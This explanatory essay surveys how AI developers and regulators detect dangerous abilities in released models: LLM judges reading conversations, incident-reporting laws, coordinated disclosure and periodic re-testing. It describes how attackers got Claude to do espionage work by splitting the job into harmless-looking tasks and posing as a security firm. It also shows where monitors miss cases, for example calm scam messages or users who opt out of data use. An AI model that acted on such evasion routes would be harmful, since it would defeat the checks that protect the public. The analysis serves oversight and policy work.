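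ChatGPT was about twice as likely to break the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave, in conversations where the mood worsened. A worsening mood is therefore a useful clue, but not a strong one. Suppose that the mood worsens in one conversation in 20, and that ChatGPT breaks the rules in 2 percent of those conversations and 1 percent of the rest. A search confined to conversations where the mood worsened would miss about nine tenths of all violations, and the judges would still have to recognise that ChatGPT had broken no rules in 98 percent of the conversations they examined.

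The judges seem fairly good at this. Working only from conversations, they detected differences between GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 that users had complained about or OpenAI had announced. More capable judges also agreed more closely with human experts about how serious a problem was, and Sheahan's results suggest that a leading model from a year earlier was not good enough. But finding known differences is easier than finding something nobody suspected.

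The method is also poor at detecting dangerous capabilities, because a user who asks for working attack code and gets it is satisfied. One of Sheahan's examples was nearly missed for this reason. A user had ChatGPT rewrite increasingly intense pleas to someone else for money, a common pattern in romance scams. The judges flagged the conversation only because they took the distress in the messages to be the user's own, which Sheahan calls "a fortunate catch". They would probably have missed a scam with calmer messages.

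The same judges could look for pleasant surprises instead. A user who writes "I didn't think you could do that" may have just found a latent capability, and would have no reason to complain about it. This search would be easy to try, but it would also flag many people who are new to chatbots, and it would miss criminals who don't mention their surprise.

Users who want a harmful result are unlikely to report it, so developers also look for dangerous subjects and suspicious patterns of use. In November 2025, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign that it had detected two months earlier and attributed to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. According to Anthropic, the group used Claude against about 30 organisations, and the model did 80 to 90 percent of the work. The attackers divided the job into harmless-looking tasks and told Claude that it was working for a security company. In October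 2025, OpenAI reported that the malicious users it caught were mostly doing familiar things faster rather than gaining new abilities to attack. Both companies can describe only the users they catch, and a group that had found a new ability would have good reason to avoid detection.

Searching by subject also produces many false alarms. Suppose that users send a model a billion prompts a day, and that 100 of these exploit a dangerous ability. A filter that catches 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags only one innocent prompt in 100,000 will produce about 10,000 false alarms a day, and fewer than 1 percent of its alarms will be real. Many of the false alarms will come from security professionals and biology students, who ask some of the same questions as criminals. The developer can have a slower, more capable model check the flagged prompts, which takes little more than computing time and does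 much less harm than suspending thousands of innocent users every day.

Privacy also limits the search. Sheahan's judges read only conversations from users whose settings allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, and a careful criminal can change that setting. But reading everyone's conversations would expose people who discussed an illness or a failing marriage with a chatbot. A developer can reduce the intrusion by having software sort conversations by topic and show staff only the topics that many users raise. However, this would hide a dangerous ability in its first weeks, when few people know about it.

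Regulators now have to rely on what developers choose to publish, and the FDA's Sentinel system suggests a compromise. A regulator could give every developer the same search program and receive only the totals. Conversations would stay with the developers, but the regulator could still see whether requests for a certain kind of attack code had suddenly begun to succeed at several companies at once. It would also learn how much people used each model, which nobody can work out from incident reports.

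### Reporting incidents

A developer can see what its model wrote but often can't see what happened next. If someone uses a model to break into a hospital's computers, the hospital is more likely than the developer to know about the damage. Incident reporting brings such accounts together, which shortens the reporting stage.

*Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) draws on 11 existing reporting systems, including ones for vaccines and aircraft, to design one for AI. The main developers would have to report a short list of severe events, such as safety-critical failures and security breaches. Businesses and ordinary users could report lesser harms voluntarily. The researchers argue that a longer compulsory list would bury serious cases under trivial ones, so they would start with a short list and have officials revise it as they learn what goes wrong.

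Companies have a reason to keep quiet about their own failures, so Gailmard and colleagues propose a safe harbour, under which a company that reported promptly and openly would escape punishment unless it had been wilfully negligent. They base this on aviation, where people can report near misses to NASA and receive protection from penalties such as suspension of a flying certificate. People are probably more willing to confide in NASA because it doesn't regulate airlines.

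The researchers would also use existing channels where possible. For example, a report about a faulty AI medical device would go to the FDA. This makes sense when the harm is confined to one industry, but it works less well for a general-purpose model. A single new ability might cause one incident at a bank and another at a power company, and the two agencies responsible might each dismiss their own case as a fluke. Gailmard and colleagues suggest that a central AI office could help by coordinating the agencies.

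Gailmard and colleagues acknowledge that reports about AI, like those about drugs, do not show how many people use the product and cover only events that people recognise. Such reports also cannot reveal a capability that nobody has used yet, because it has caused no event to report.

Several governments have nevertheless made some reports compulsory.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | What developers must report | Deadline |
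|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Serious incidents involving the most advanced general-purpose models | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code of practice, depending on the harm |
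| New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect in January 2027 | Safety incidents | 72 hours |

California defines a critical safety incident narrowly, much as Gailmard and colleagues recommend. Most of the definition concerns events that kill or injure someone, but it also covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. Members of the public can also report incidents.

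These deadlines begin only once the company knows about the incident. If a 72-hour limit had applied to the Medicare breach from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report it by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. The limit would not have shortened the 54 days before 12 August. California's 15-day limit would have made the report two weeks earlier, but the state's law probably didn't cover the breach, because nobody was hurt. A company that discovers a dangerous ability in a released model but sees no sign that anyone has used it will usually have no incident to report.

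Australia is planning stricter rules. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that a new regulator could impose "significant penalties" on AI companies that do not "rapidly" notify the government of cybersecurity incidents, or that refuse independent checks of their models. A government review also suggested making it a crime for a company to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by its model.

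Penalties for late reports encourage companies to pass on what they know. But if the duty to report starts only when a company discovers an incident, and the incident may lead to prosecution, the company has a reason not to look hard for incidents. A safe harbour would reduce that problem. A regulator could also require developers to review their agents' activity within a fixed time, such as a week, which would address the longest part of the Medicare delay.

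### Warning defenders before the public

Coordinated disclosure is meant to warn defenders before anything goes wrong. Security researchers have long used it for software. They report a flaw privately to the software's maker and publish the details only after the maker has had time to fix it. In 2024 a group of policy researchers proposed a similar process for dangerous AI capabilities.

Under their proposal, a developer, hired tester or independent researcher who found such a capability would tell a coordinator, preferably a government office. The coordinator would assess the reports and send the serious ones to people who could act on them, and the public would learn of the capability later. If a model proved very good at attacking power grids, for example, the coordinator would alert the agency responsible for protecting them. That agency would verify the finding, then work with the developer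 to use the same model to find and repair weak points. For a biological danger, companies that make DNA to order could improve their screening of customers' requests.

This arrangement would speed up reporting and response, but someone would still have to find the capability first. The coordinator would also need a clear definition of what to report. If the definition were vague, cautious companies would report everything to avoid blame, while others would stay silent because they weren't sure the law protected them.

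The extra time helps defenders only while malicious people don't know about the capability or can't get a model that has it. A developer that finds a dangerous capability before release can prevent that access for a while. After release, any user might discover it, so defenders have to work quickly unless the developer restricts the model.

Governments and companies tried something like coordinated disclosure in December 2026. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) said that while testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had promptly told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. On 2 December the government called for a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods based on different mathematics that do not share the weaknesses. Three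 days later the companies confirmed their part in the discovery but withheld their methods. They also said they would finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, instead of in several years' time.

The finders told the government before the public, as the 2024 proposal recommended. But the announcement came long before most organisations could have fixed the problem, because nobody can replace the internet's cryptography in secret. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that a week of conflicting warnings unsettled markets. An established coordinator might have arranged a single clear announcement, though some alarm was probably unavoidable. The companies' statement also mentions no reports to governments other than that of the US, although people in every country rely on the internet.

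Announcing that a weakness exists also helps attackers, because they learn that a search is likely to succeed. The companies seem to have decided that defenders would gain more. They cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Anthropic's decision to publish its attacks on HAWK and a weakened version of AES in July was easier, because the attacks affected no system in use. It seems reasonable to publish the details when nobody depends on the vulnerable system, and otherwise to publish only what defenders need in order to act.

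Secrecy also makes it harder to learn from what happened. The companies are not publishing exact dates of discovery, so outsiders can't measure how long each stage took. Without the methods, outsiders can't easily test whether models already released could have found the same weaknesses, as researchers did for the software flaws linked to Mythos. The government could keep the dates and methods on file and publish them once most organisations have moved to the new cryptography.

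### Testing released models again

Regularly re-testing a released model with the latest prompts and tools shortens the observation stage. Unlike usage analysis, it can reveal an ability that nobody has used yet, and it doesn't require reading anyone's conversations.

Suppose a new method makes a released model dangerous at some random moment, and the developer re-tests the model every m months using the latest methods. If the test is good enough to detect the danger, the developer will learn of it after m/2 months on average and m months at worst. With a test every six months, the average delay is three months, about as long as the delays over the Medicare breach and the Philadelphia tip. A model in use for only a year would have one or two such tests.

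*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examines what 12 companies promised in their safety frameworks, which are published policies for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks from their models. The researchers, from the non-profit organisation SaferAI, scored each framework against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34 percent.

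Few of the companies had committed to a testing schedule. Seven of the 12 scored 10 percent or less on how often they would test their models. Anthropic received full marks for setting intervals based on both time and changes in computing. Naver, a South Korean company, promised tests every three months or whenever performance had increased sixfold. Microsoft promised to re-evaluate models at least every six months to account for better tools and further training.

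Testing repeatedly for the same dangers would still miss unexpected ones. Nine of the 12 companies scored 10 percent or less on having a process to identify new kinds of risk after release. Meta did better than most, with plans to hold periodic exercises to think of new threats and to create tests for them. But Stelling and colleagues found that its plans lacked detail because Meta did not say how often the exercises would happen.

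These scores measure written promises, and a company may do more or less than it has promised. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without a document describing the model, although it had promised in its framework to share evaluation results. SaferAI had helped one of the 12 companies, G42 of the United Arab Emirates, write its framework, which ranked third. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy that the researchers had assessed, so its score may no longer apply.

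The law now gives some of these promises more weight. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is unclear. A company can also avoid that risk by promising very little, whereas the EU's code of practice is more specific and generally expects signatories to update safety reports on their most capable models at least every six months.

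Cost will limit how much a company can re-test. Mythos used about $100,000 of computing to find its attack on HAWK, and no company is likely to repeat a search of that size every few months for every dangerous subject. A company could run cheap tests often and save the expensive ones for when something has changed, such as the release of a much better tool or a surprising report from a user. Usage analysis and incident reports would help it decide what to test, much as drug regulators who see a signal in one source go on to check another.

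### The time available before open-weight models catch up

Much of this surveillance is impossible when users run an open-weight model on their own computers. Outsiders can still report incidents and re-test the model, but by the time they find a dangerous ability, criminals may already have a copy.

Hosted models can provide an earlier warning, because they usually acquire new abilities first. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models were six to seven months behind the leading models in cybersecurity. If a hosted model released in January can attack software in a new way, people will probably be able to download a model with a similar ability in July or August. The time that defenders have to prepare is

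$$W = G - L$$

where G is the gap between the two kinds of model and L is the time from the hosted model's release until defenders learn what it can do. If they learn within a week, they have about six months. If it takes 88 days, as with the Medicare breach, they have three to four. A developer that relied only on six-monthly tests might discover the ability just as an open-weight model acquired it.

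The gap is a rough average, and a particular ability could spread much faster or more slowly. Someone might steal a hosted model, or a small open-weight model might be good enough when combined with the right software, as AISLE's tests suggest for some software flaws. But a developer that finds a dangerous ability before release can give defenders more than six or seven months. For the cryptographic weaknesses, the companies gave themselves up to about seven months from their statement to finish moving their own systems. Hospitals and small businesses will presumably need longer.

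The maker of an open-weight model could offer it only as a hosted service for the first few months. The maker could then search conversations, collect reports and re-test the model while withdrawing it was still possible. This would delay the benefits of open release, and a company whose competitors published immediately would have little reason to wait. A few months would also be too short to reveal an ability that users take a year to find.
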